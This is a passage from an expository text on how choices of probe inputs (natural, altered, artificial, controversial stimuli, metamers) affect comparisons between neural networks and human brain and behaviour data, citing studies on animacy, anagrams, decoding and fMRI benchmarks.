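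Similarity measures also have a mathematical defence. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that CKA and some related measures can be read as the agreement between the best linear detectors one could train on each system, given certain limits on the detectors' weights. A high score then means that similar information is available to a simple readout of either system. This is true of R and M on the original photographs, where a detector can learn the same categories from either one, but it stops being true once a frog is added to the set. The defence therefore supports the claim about the probe set but not the stronger claims. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* adds that standard alignment scores cannot distinguish networks that share the same circuits from networks whose combined outputs merely look the same.

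The probe set can also produce false disagreement between systems. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) examines inputs with symmetries, which make many different internal arrangements equally good for the network, though their similarity matrices can differ considerably. A network may even drift from one arrangement to another during continued training, changing its similarity matrix. A low similarity score on a symmetrical probe set is therefore weak evidence that two systems do different things.

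### Mugs shaped like cows

Neuroscientists have asked whether the human visual system responds to life or to the look of living things. Ordinary photographs cannot answer this, because nearly everything in them that looks like an animal is one. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) separated the two with zoomorphic objects, which are artefacts made to look like animals. Its probe set has 27 images in nine groups of three, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug.

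They compared two hypotheses, each with its own matrix. The animacy hypothesis groups the cow mug with the mug, while the appearance hypothesis groups it with the cow. The set covers only three of the four combinations of animacy and appearance, because it has no living animal that doesn't look like one. Even so, the correlation between the two matrices is only 0.07. Without the nine lookalikes, the matrices would be identical and their correlation would be 1, as it was for life and fur.

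Seventeen people took part, and the brain analysis used scans from 16 of them. Participants also arranged the images on a screen according to how similar they seemed. The networks were VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, both trained to classify photographs into 1,000 categories but never to tell animals from objects. The correlations with the two hypotheses were:

| | Animacy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgments | 0.66 | 0.41 |
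| VGG-19, last layer | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet, last layer | 0.55 | −0.01 |

In the brain, by contrast, activity in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, followed appearance significantly more closely than animacy. The response to a cow mug was much like the response to a cow, even when participants were judging whether each image depicted a living animal, which required them to group the cow mug with the mug. In the front part of the region, the response to a cow mug was also closer to the response to the cow than to the responses to other animals, but it was not reliably closer to the response to the mug than to the responses to other objects.

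Whether the networks are "human-like" depends on which human data they are compared with. They group cow mugs with mugs, as people mostly do when they judge similarity, but the same people's visual cortex does not. The networks' high correlation with the animacy hypothesis also does not show that they have a concept of life. The lookalikes remove one confound, but a cow mug still shares its material, size and function with an ordinary mug, so a network that responded to glazed surfaces would also group the two together.

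Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, showed the same 27 images to 30 people while recording electrical activity from the scalp, which gives much better timing than a brain scan. For most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds after an image appeared, classifiers were much worse at distinguishing lookalikes from animals than from ordinary objects. Signs that the brain registered the lookalikes as objects were weaker and came later. Since the resemblance to animals is present in the first wave of activity, Chen and colleagues argue that the absence of feedback connections alone does not explain why networks lack it.

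### Training the bias into a network

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) retrained the last two layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to find out what would give a network this animal bias. They trained one version to group zoomorphic objects with animals and another to group them with ordinary objects. They then tested each version on 99 images, 33 of each kind, and compared it with the cortical recordings on the original 27 images.

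| Network | Correlation with animal bias | Correlation with object bias | Match with anterior visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AlexNet | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Trained towards animal bias | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Trained towards object bias | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The first two columns are unsurprising, since a network that learns to group cow mugs with cows will probably do the same with new examples. The third is more informative because the training used no brain data. The correlation with cortex more than doubled, though at 0.18 it is still weak. The version trained in the wrong direction also scored slightly above the original, so part of the gain may come from learning any two-way division.

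Duyck and colleagues also tested several less direct explanations. They trained networks to distinguish animals from objects without any zoomorphic examples, to recognise faces and bodies, to rely on shape over texture, and to use categories that matter in everyday life. They also tested networks with recurrent connections and networks trained with language. None of these networks showed the bias. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people acquire it through experience, perhaps because children grow up with cuddly toys and learn to see them as animals. The experiment shows that such experience would be enough to produce the bias in a network, but it does not show that it produces the bias in children.

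### Crossing more than two features

Animals are alive, look like animals, have agency, move and behave unpredictably, so these five features usually occur together. Jozwik, Najarro and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, tried to separate them by finding objects with different combinations of the features. Five yes-or-no features have 32 combinations, and eleven people who tried to name an object for each managed 29. Another 26 people rated 300 images of such objects on all five features, and a search algorithm then picked 128 images to minimize the correlations between the features.

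The final set covers 26 of the 32 combinations, with images of robots, shadows, volcanoes, a human foetus and a person on life support. The highest correlation between any two features is 0.36, compared with 0.64 when the researchers selected images at random. If two systems each respond to one feature, the rule of squares implies that their false agreement would fall from about 0.41 to 0.13, though the rule is only approximate for ratings like these. Jozwik and colleagues doubt that natural images can remove the correlations entirely, so they combined the design with a statistical analysis that measures how much of the data each feature explains beyond what the other four explain.

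When 19 participants rated how animate each image was, being alive and having agency affected their ratings most. In their brain scans, being alive was the only one of the five features that didn't explain a significant share of the activity. A null result from 19 people could reflect noise, but it fits what Bracci and colleagues found with cow mugs. *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex* similarly concludes that the apparent gradual scale of animacy in this region came from how closely each animal resembles human faces and bodies. If these results are right, visual cortex is a poor stand-in for system R. A researcher who used it as the trusted reference for "alive" and tested only ordinary photographs would draw the wrong conclusion about both the reference and the model.

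Full crossing also quickly becomes impractical. Ten features would need 1,024 combinations, so the researcher has to decide which confounds are plausible enough to separate.

### Visual anagrams

Generative image models can also help separate features by changing one while holding almost everything else fixed. A visual anagram is an image that shows one thing in one orientation and something else when rotated. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, generated six: dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat. Photographs of a dog and a boot differ in curvature, texture and much else. In the anagram, the dog and the boot are made of the same pixels, rotated, so animacy changes while nearly all such low-level features stay constant.

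Boger and Firestone ran eight preregistered experiments on how people respond to these images. In two memory experiments, participants saw five images for a second and, after a three-second gap, had to spot which one had changed. They were 3.7 and 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the change was from animate to inanimate or the reverse, although nobody had mentioned animacy to them. In four visual search experiments, people found a target 79 to 124 milliseconds faster when it differed in animacy from the images around it. The images rule out the suggestion from earlier work that differences in curvature explain such effects.

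Rotation changes an image's orientation and outline, so the researchers repeated the search task with silhouettes of the same images. Among 145 participants, the advantage was 76 milliseconds for the anagrams and 2 milliseconds for the silhouettes. In the last experiment, written words such as "dog" and "boot" produced no advantage either, which suggests the effect depends on seeing the objects and not just on thinking of their names.

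Boger and Firestone acknowledge one remaining confound. All six animate things are natural and all six inanimate things are manufactured, so that difference might explain the effects. Testing natural but inanimate things, such as rocks, trees and lakes, would separate the two. Unlike the cow mug, anagrams also cannot separate appearance from identity, because the picture that looks like a dog also depicts a dog. And because these experiments measured accuracy and speed, they show that animacy, or something closely tied to it, affects human vision, but they do not compare human representations with a network's.

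In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested networks directly with a related kind of anagram. They generated images made of 16 square patches that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The two images contain the same patches, and so the same local texture, but differ in overall shape. A model gets credit for a pair only if it identifies both images, which with nine categories would happen by chance about once in 81 pairs.

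The test therefore separates shape from texture, the two features in Grujičić's example. Doshi and colleagues ran it on 86 models. Two of them have the same basic transformer design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The one trained on category labels scored 76.35% on ImageNet but 23.61% on the anagrams, while the one trained on images paired with text scored 74.96% and 77.78%. The two look interchangeable on ordinary photographs because texture and shape lead to the same answer there, whichever one a model relies on.

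An older test for the same problem uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture and records which object the model reports. Doshi and colleagues point out that a model can do better on this test just by becoming worse at using texture. For example, training on images with altered textures considerably raised the preference for shape but had little or no effect on anagram scores. A test that sets two features against each other shows which one the model favors, but measuring how well the model uses one of them requires holding the other constant.

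### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

A researcher who cannot make new inputs, perhaps because the brain recordings already exist, can instead remove the confound from the data by calculation. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addresses a very general confound, the similarity of the inputs. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even one with random weights, so all networks look somewhat alike.

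Let K be the table of similarities between inputs within one layer of a network, and K⁰ the same kind of table computed from the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues replace K with

$$dK=K-\hat{\alpha}K^{0},\qquad \hat{\alpha}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^{0}_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(K^{0}_{ij}\right)^{2}}$$

Here i and j run over the inputs, and α̂ is the multiple of K⁰ that leaves the smallest remainder, measured by the Frobenius norm. The researchers do the same for the second network, adjust both remainders slightly so that each is again a valid table of similarities, and compute CKA from them. The same subtraction works for RSA, with distances in place of similarities.

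An example with 20 photographs and the first layer of several image networks illustrates the problem. Two networks whose weights had been scrambled with random noise had a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a version of it retrained on a related task scored only 0.95, although they should have had far more in common. After the subtraction, the related pair scored higher than the random pair, at 0.72 compared with 0.43.

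In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often each measure could tell 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while the corrected version identified them all. From the fifth block on, neither measure identified more than 4%. The researchers suggest that the trained networks may really differ there, since they had learned different categories. They also acknowledge that the formula assumes input similarity simply adds to the rest, which may not hold in deep layers. The correction barely raised the correlation between a network's similarity to a reference model and its accuracy on distorted images, from 0.139 to 0.145.

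The subtraction can also remove too much. Photographs of dogs have similar pixels partly because dogs look alike, so the formula may discard some of the structure that a concept of "dog" depends on.

Its more basic limit is that K⁰ has to contain the confound. R and M have identical tables on the original four photographs. Whatever K⁰ we choose, the formula subtracts the same amount from both, so the remainders are also identical and CKA is still 1. The one exception is a K⁰ that records only fur. It would match both tables exactly, so the remainders would be all zeros and CKA would be undefined (0 divided by 0). No calculation can separate two features that always occur together in the data, but adding the frog and the fur coat to the probe set separates R from M.

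Controlling for pixel similarity would also miss the single pixel in the work of Dujmović and colleagues, but for a different reason. One pixel has almost no effect on the overall similarity of two photographs, so a table of pixel similarities would barely reflect it. To subtract its influence, the researcher would have to suspect that the pixel mattered and compute a table from its positions.

The method can be very effective when someone thinks of the right feature. Untrained language models predict human brain activity surprisingly well, and some researchers took this as evidence that the transformer design is itself brain-like. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) shows that these models explain no brain activity beyond what two simple, easily measured features explain, the length of a sentence and its position.

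Other standard precautions have the same weakness. Cross-validation, which fits an analysis to some of the data and tests it on the rest, doesn't help if the confound runs through the whole set. Counterbalancing, which gives each category the same mix of some other feature, requires knowing which feature to balance. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes unknown confounds from rich images. Among other things, they recommend running controlled experiments that manipulate the images and testing competing models on inputs where their predictions differ. A later workshop paper by the same team, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), says researchers must alter the images to remove the confounds before using RSA to compare networks with people.

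## Choosing between natural, altered and artificial inputs

Researchers take natural inputs from the world unchanged and make artificial ones, such as striped patterns or computer-generated shapes, from scratch. Altered images are a compromise between the two. The choice of input can decide the result, because a network may match the brain closely on photographs but poorly on abstract shapes.

### What speaks for each kind

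Natural inputs resemble those a system receives in use, so a fair sample of them can support the population claim. But their features are correlated, as life and fur were in the four photographs, and large collections often contain many examples of a few kinds of thing. *An ecologically motivated image dataset* points out that ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 120 breeds of dog and no category for humans. A sample with equal numbers from each category would be 12% dogs.

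Photographs from the internet also differ from what people see. Madan, Li and colleagues write in *Improving out-of-distribution generalization by mimicking the human visual diet* that babies see a few places in many variations, whereas ImageNet has single snapshots of millions of places. So web photographs may be a fair sample for a network that classifies them but a biased one for a child's visual system.

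With artificial inputs, a researcher can rotate a striped pattern by ten degrees and change nothing else. But such inputs may barely engage the parts of a system that matter in normal use, or may produce activity that never occurs in normal use. For *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026) showed eight people 284 images, most of them spiral patterns, coloured noise and single words. The images produced a strong signal in early visual areas but a weaker one in later areas, probably because they had so little complex content.

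Altered inputs keep the subject and change one aspect of it. An elephant is still recognisable after a filter has removed the fine detail, so any change in a network's response must come from the missing detail. Controlled experiments like this can expose patterns that people largely ignore but that help a network with the task it was trained on. *Comparative Vision Science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls these patterns shortcuts. However, the experiments test only the features that researchers think to change.

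Neuroscientists disagree about how much weight each kind of input deserves. Haider Al-Tahan and colleagues defend naturalistic tasks in a study from *Visual Processing in Brains and Models I*, a session of the 2025 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) conference. They asked 220 people and 169 networks to name objects that had been moved, resized or rotated. Both groups handled changes in position and size well, but the networks had more trouble with rotation and changes of context. Al-Tahan and colleagues argue that models of everyday vision need realistic tests because everyday vision involves all of these changes. Their images were computer-generated, so "naturalistic" describes the situation and not the source of the images.

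Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) defend artificial stimuli in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*. They argue that decades of research with simple shapes have revealed much about the visual system because the same neural circuits process shapes and real objects. A network that models those circuits should therefore match the brain on both.

The two camps are partly arguing about different claims. Results from shapes that people never encounter cannot refute a claim about photographs of household objects, but they can refute the claim that a network and the visual cortex represent objects in the same way.

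### Fourteen networks on real and artificial objects

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared 14 image networks with fMRI recordings from three experiments. The images showed real objects from eight categories (bodies, cars, cats, chairs, elephants, faces, houses and scissors) and artificial objects from nine families of computer-generated 3D shapes. Each category had ten images.

| Experiment | Participants | Images |
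|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Eight real categories, in the original and with contrast, brightness and level of detail equalised |
| 2 | 10 | Six of the real categories, in the original, with only fine detail and with only coarse detail |
| 3 | 6 | Eight real categories and nine artificial ones |

They averaged the responses to the ten images in each category before computing distances. This reduces noise but leaves only 28 distances for eight categories, 36 for nine and 15 for six. To score a network, they divided its correlation with a brain region by the lower bound of the noise ceiling and squared the result. If the correlation were 0.62 and the lower bound 0.80, the score would be (0.62/0.80)² ≈ 0.60, meaning that the network captures 60% of the variance a model could be expected to explain.

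In the first experiment, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 fully matched the early visual areas V1 to V3 on the original photographs. No network fully matched the two higher regions that process objects, where the best score across the experiments was about 60%. Filtering or equalising the photographs did not change this pattern.

With the artificial objects, no network fully matched V1 or V2 any more, and only one fully matched the higher regions. The match in the early areas weakened significantly for VGG-16 (p = 0.003 in V1) and GoogLeNet (p = 0.012), but the change for AlexNet was just short of significance (p = 0.062). If the study had used only photographs, altered or not, several networks would have appeared to be complete models of early vision.

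The experiments had few participants, which is a reason for some caution, especially about the successes. "Fully matched" means the score was not significantly below 1, and a test on six people can easily miss a moderate shortfall. The failures are more reliable because they were large enough to show up even in such small groups. In the third experiment, the same six people saw both the real and the artificial objects, so differences between people cannot explain the fall.

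Earlier fMRI studies had reported closer matches between networks and the brain. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam point out that in one of them the lower bound of the noise ceiling was only about 0.15 to 0.2, which a mediocre model can reach. They suggest that networks group the artificial shapes mainly by local features, while the brain also uses overall shape. Training a network on images with altered textures, which makes it rely more on shape, did not make it match the brain more closely.

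One could object that the test is unfair because the networks had learned only from photographs. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam answer a similar objection by arguing that if two systems represent objects in the same way, they should also respond alike to images that are new to both. This is a good reply if the claim is about a shared mechanism, but it is less convincing as a judgment of the networks' design, since people have spent years looking at toys, drawings and building blocks that a collection of photographs may largely lack.

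### Thousands of photographs of about forty kinds

A less obvious problem with natural inputs is that they can be numerous without being diverse. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains fMRI recordings from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. Researchers have used it to train decoders, programs that use brain activity to reconstruct what a person is looking at. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano et al., 2024) examined two decoders that had produced realistic results. Both translate brain activity into lists of numbers that describe the picture, partly using CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. They then pass these numbers to an image generator.

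On NSD, the better of the two decoders captured most of the layout and content of the test photographs. Both did much worse on a second dataset, Deeprecon, whose designers kept the training and test categories apart. According to *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025), Deeprecon has 1,200 training photographs, 50 test photographs and 40 artificial test images. When people had viewed simple geometric shapes, the decoders produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. An older method gave faithful results on both datasets, so the Deeprecon recordings contained the necessary information.

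Shirakawa and colleagues traced the difference to the photographs in NSD. They mapped the photographs by the content of their captions and found only about 40 clusters, most of which could be described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and often there was a training photograph with the same subject and a similar layout. A decoder could therefore do well by recognising the kind of scene and generating a typical example.

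Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the predicted CLIP features were almost always closer to those of at least one of the 8,859 training images than to those of the correct test image. In the second, the researchers removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data, and the decoder's accuracy in assigning pictures from that cluster correctly was often 0%.

The mathematics of linear regression, which both decoders use for the translation step, explains why. The predicted features for a new brain recording are

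$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,y_i$$

where yᵢ is the list of features of training image i, N is the number of training images and the weight mᵢ depends on the new recording. Every prediction is thus a weighted mixture of the training images' features. If some feature is zero in all the training images, it will be zero in every prediction, whatever the person is looking at. Shirakawa and colleagues call this confinement "output dimension collapse".

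Adding more photographs of the same kinds does not help. In simulations with a fixed amount of training data, a decoder trained on few clusters never identified a new one, while a decoder trained on many identified new clusters as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew only in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. A dataset can therefore support generalisation without including every kind of thing, as long as it varies along all the relevant dimensions.

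A decoder trained on a small set of artificial images can generalize to new kinds of images. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes a decoder trained on 440 random patterns in a 10 × 10 grid, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns. It reconstructed geometric shapes and letters that were absent from its training data, because it predicted each small part of the grid separately and then combined the predictions. However, the patterns were coarse, and the method provides little evidence about how the brain represents objects.

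The usual measure of success hid the problem. In pairwise identification, a reconstruction counts as correct if it resembles the true image more than it resembles another test image. Suppose the test set has k equally common categories, and the decoder guesses between images of the same category but chooses correctly between categories with probability q. Its expected accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)q$$

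With two categories and q = 1, a decoder that knows nothing beyond the category scores 75%. With 40 categories it would score 98.75%.

A probe set for RSA or CKA can have the same weakness. Ten thousand photographs of 40 kinds may test little more than whether two systems tell those kinds apart. The number of kinds can also mislead if one dominates, so a better measure is 1/Σp², where p is each kind's share of the set. This gives 40 when all 40 kinds are equally common, but only 3.9 when one kind makes up half the set and the other 39 share the rest equally.

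### Withholding a concept from training

In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) made cluster removal a more exact test. For each of twelve broad concepts, such as "animal", they removed every photograph containing the concept from one person's training data and tested the decoder only on photographs that contained it. They used human labels instead of clusters because a cluster-based split can leave animals in the training data, such as a small dog in the corner of a picture.

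An object detector identified objects in the reconstructions. The table shows the share of those objects that belonged to the concept, averaged over four people and all twelve concepts. The last column shows the results with artificial training data added, as explained below.

| Decoder | Concept included | Concept withheld | Withheld, with generated recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.273 |
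| MindEye2 | 0.443 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| Brain-IT | 0.495 | 0.312 | 0.386 |

MindEye2 kept only 22% of its score, although it had learned from other people's responses to the same concept. Removing an equal number of random photographs without the concept barely lowered the score, so the loss came from the missing concept, not the smaller dataset. A standard identification score based on CLIP fell only from 93.0% to 83.5%, which would have made the problem look much milder.

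Encoders, which work in the opposite direction and predict brain activity from an image, did far better. Kim and colleagues tested one by decoding the activity it predicted, and found that it kept 87% of its score for the withheld concept. They attribute this to its pretrained image network, which already represents animals even if the person's recordings include none. They then used the encoder to generate recordings for the missing photographs and added these to the decoders' training data. This recovered 37% to 87% of the drop in the decoders' performance, depending on the decoder and the measure.

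Generated brain recordings are useful for training a decoder, but they should not replace a trusted reference. Because a network produces them, comparing another network with them would partly compare the two networks and be misleading about agreement with the brain. Withholding a concept, by contrast, needs no new recordings and works on any dataset with good labels.

### Brain models on synthetic images

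Gifford and colleagues scanned the same eight people who took part in NSD while they viewed 284 synthetic images, to give the dataset a test outside its usual range. They trained linear models to predict brain activity from a network's activations on NSD photographs, then tested them on other NSD photographs and on the synthetic images. Predictions were worse on the synthetic images, even after allowing for noise. Part of the gap arose because the synthetic images were necessarily shown in a different session from the training photographs. When the test photographs also came from a different session, the score on them fell by 6.5 percentage points.

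The synthetic images also changed the ranking of models. On photographs, AlexNet predicted early visual areas better than a newer transformer did, while the transformer predicted later areas better, with differences of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On synthetic images, the transformer predicted both better, by up to 25 points. Two versions of another network that differed only in how they were trained showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with differences of up to 5 points on photographs and 10 on synthetic images.

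Natural images can also provide an unfamiliar test. Gifford and colleagues sorted the brain responses to NSD photographs into 15 clusters and withheld the cluster farthest from the rest. Accuracy on that cluster was lower than on ordinary test photographs but higher than on synthetic images. Across the classes of synthetic image, accuracy tended to fall as the brain responses became less like those in the training data, but the relationship was modest (rank correlation of −0.36).

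Organisers of public benchmarks have begun to act on such results. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (2025), a competition to predict brain responses to films, announced that it would choose winners solely by performance on material unlike the training films. At CCN, Johannes Roth and Martin Hebart compared existing image sets with 120 million natural photographs and found that the sets covered only a limited part of the photographs' range. Even moderately sized sets generalised well if they came from a diverse pool, and the pool's diversity mattered more than the sampling method.

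The Vision Sciences Society's *Scene Perception* (2026) describes LAION-fMRI, a dataset Hebart's group has since built along these lines. Five people viewed 25,844 images. Most were photographs from the same pool of 120 million, and the rest were abstract shapes, visual illusions and pictures the researchers took themselves.

### A rule for mixing the three kinds

A reasonable rule is to draw most of the probe set from a broad pool of the natural inputs the claim covers, add altered copies of some of them for each plausible confound, and include a smaller set of artificial inputs to test features that hardly vary among the natural ones. The researcher should then score each kind separately.

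Pooling natural and artificial inputs can produce a high RSA score for two systems that agree on little within either kind. For example, 100 photographs and 100 striped patterns form 9,900 pairs of the same kind and 10,000 mixed pairs. Suppose that in both systems the distances average 0.5 within a kind and 1 between kinds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each average, and that these deviations are unrelated across the two systems. The RSA score is 0.25/4 divided by (0.25/4 + 0.01), or 0.86, although within either kind it would be about 0. The pooled score shows only that both systems distinguish photographs from striped patterns.

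## Selecting inputs on which models disagree

Even a representative sample of natural inputs does little to distinguish two accurate models. If two digit classifiers are each 99% accurate, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 2% of images. A random set of 100 images therefore contains, on average, at most two on which they disagree.

Accuracy doesn't establish which network is closer to human vision either. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) imagine a network that learns to distinguish pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network that detects traces of the camera could be very accurate on ordinary photographs. A less accurate network that ignored the camera might still be closer to human vision.

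When researchers know which difference between models to look for, they can design inputs to reveal it. *Let's disagree to agree* (Cheung, Grant and colleagues, 2024) compared 100 convolutional networks, whose layers combine only neighbouring parts of an image, with 100 attention-based networks, which can combine distant parts. CKA separated the two types much more clearly on images of squares placed at random distances from each other than on ImageNet photographs. Researchers who don't know where two models differ have to search for inputs that reveal the difference.

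### Controversial stimuli

Golan and colleagues call an input controversial if two models give clearly different responses to it. They make such images as follows:

1. Choose two models, A and B, and two classes, such as the digits 7 and 3.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Compute a score that is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising.
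5. Keep the image if its score is at least 0.75.
6. Ask people which digits they see in it.

The score for an image x is

$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(7\mid x),\;1-p_A(3\mid x),\;p_B(3\mid x),\;1-p_B(7\mid x)\}$$

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability, according to model A, that x contains a 7. Each digit has its own probability, so a model can detect two digits in an image or none. Suppose A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.10 and 0.90. The four terms are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, and the score is 0.90. For an ordinary 7, both models might give 0.98 and 0.01, and the score would be 0.01.

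People cannot agree with both models about a controversial image, so their answer always counts against at least one of them, and against both if they see neither digit. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. This is an advantage over adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a single model, because researchers who make them usually have to assume that the alteration has not changed what people see. However, the search for controversial images misses any image that both models misread in the same way, because its score is low.

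In the first experiment, Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They selected 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models and added 100 ordinary digits. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' probabilities.

Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to assign labels to images. The images on which two of these models disagreed usually looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong. A generative model also learns what images of each digit look like. When a discriminative model disagreed with a generative one, people could almost always recognise a digit in the image, and it was the one the generative model had detected. Over the whole set, a generative model called Analysis by Synthesis predicted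 the human ratings best, although no model reached the noise ceiling. On the 100 ordinary digits alone, it did worse than the discriminative models, so a test using only those digits would have favoured a different model.

The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 image classifiers and 60 participants. The best model overall combined discriminative and generative training, but a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet did better on ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative element. The mixed results fit that suggestion but also count against every model tested, because a correct model of human recognition should have done best on both kinds of image.

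The method takes more work as the number of classes grows. ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 ordered pairs of classes for each pair of models, so Golan and colleagues propose using only a sample of them. Text poses a different problem because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues adapted the method to nine language models in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements*, generating pairs of sentences for which two models disagree about which is more likely.

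### Controversial sounds and brain recordings

A brain scan records thousands of voxels, too many to make a separate stimulus for each. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) therefore looks for a single set of sounds for which two models predict different responses across the whole auditory cortex. One model was a standard speech-recognition network. The other had the same design but was trained adversarially, meaning that it learned to classify inputs correctly even when they had been altered to fool it.

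With natural sounds, the two models predicted the fMRI responses of 30 people almost equally well. Their predictions were so highly correlated that the data could not have been used to tell which model was better. Any brain response must match two perfectly correlated predictions equally well. If the predictions are uncorrelated, a response that correlates at 0.8 with one can correlate at no more than 0.6 with the other, because the squares of the two correlations can sum to at most 1.

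Skrill and colleagues generated new sounds by reducing the covariance between the two models' predictions in every voxel while keeping the predicted responses strong enough to stand out from scanner noise. They then scanned six new people. The adversarially trained model predicted responses to these sounds slightly better than responses to natural ones, while the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

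*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports a similar contrast in vision. Models trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset barely differed in how well they predicted responses to new photographs (normalised variance of 0.002), but differed far more in how much their predictions changed when the researchers altered the photographs imperceptibly (variance of 0.025).

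These tests are severe, but they don't represent a model's typical performance. An optimiser exploits any weakness it can find, and standard networks are known to be easy to push into strange responses. The near-zero score shows that the standard model does not correctly describe how the auditory cortex responds to sound in general, but the model still predicts responses to natural sounds as well as its rival does.

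### Model metamers

A second model isn't always necessary. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. In the earlier example, the dog and the fur coat are metamers for system M, which responds only to fur. People can easily tell them apart, so M ignores a difference that matters to human recognition.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for real networks. They recorded a layer's activations for a natural image or sound, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations in that layer. Nothing else constrained the result. Each later stage of these networks depends only on the output of the earlier ones, so a match at one stage carries through to the end and the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.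 They kept a metamer only if its label matched and its activations were much closer to the original's than the activations of two random natural inputs are to each other.

They then asked people what each metamer showed. If a network ignores only what human recognition ignores, people should still be able to name the object. Asking whether the metamer looked identical to the original would have been too strict, since people can notice differences that don't affect what the object is.

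In the first experiment, 22 people sorted images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of five standard image networks, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks classified these late-stage metamers as accurately as the original images. Two speech networks showed the same pattern when 20 people tried to identify words. People also failed to recognise late-stage metamers from networks trained without category labels or on images with altered textures. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, but late-stage metamers never became as recognisable as natural inputs.

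Standard comparisons with the brain had given little sign of this problem. At the time, four of the five image networks ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Across 26 vision models, benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the models' metamers.

Other networks also had trouble recognising the late-stage metamers of standard networks, and the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has idiosyncrasies in which differences between inputs it ignores. Individual people might have such idiosyncrasies too, in which case the failure would not set networks apart from humans. The same method cannot test this directly in people, because it requires access to all of a system's activations. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial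 training and some design changes reduce the idiosyncrasies, so a recognition system can do without at least some of them. A 2026 paper, *MAME*, uses human responses in the search for metamers.

The test can rule out the claim that a network and a person ignore the same things, but support for the claim has to come from other evidence. A system that merely copied its input would pass every time, because its only metamer would be the original image.

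### Choosing natural sentences by swapping

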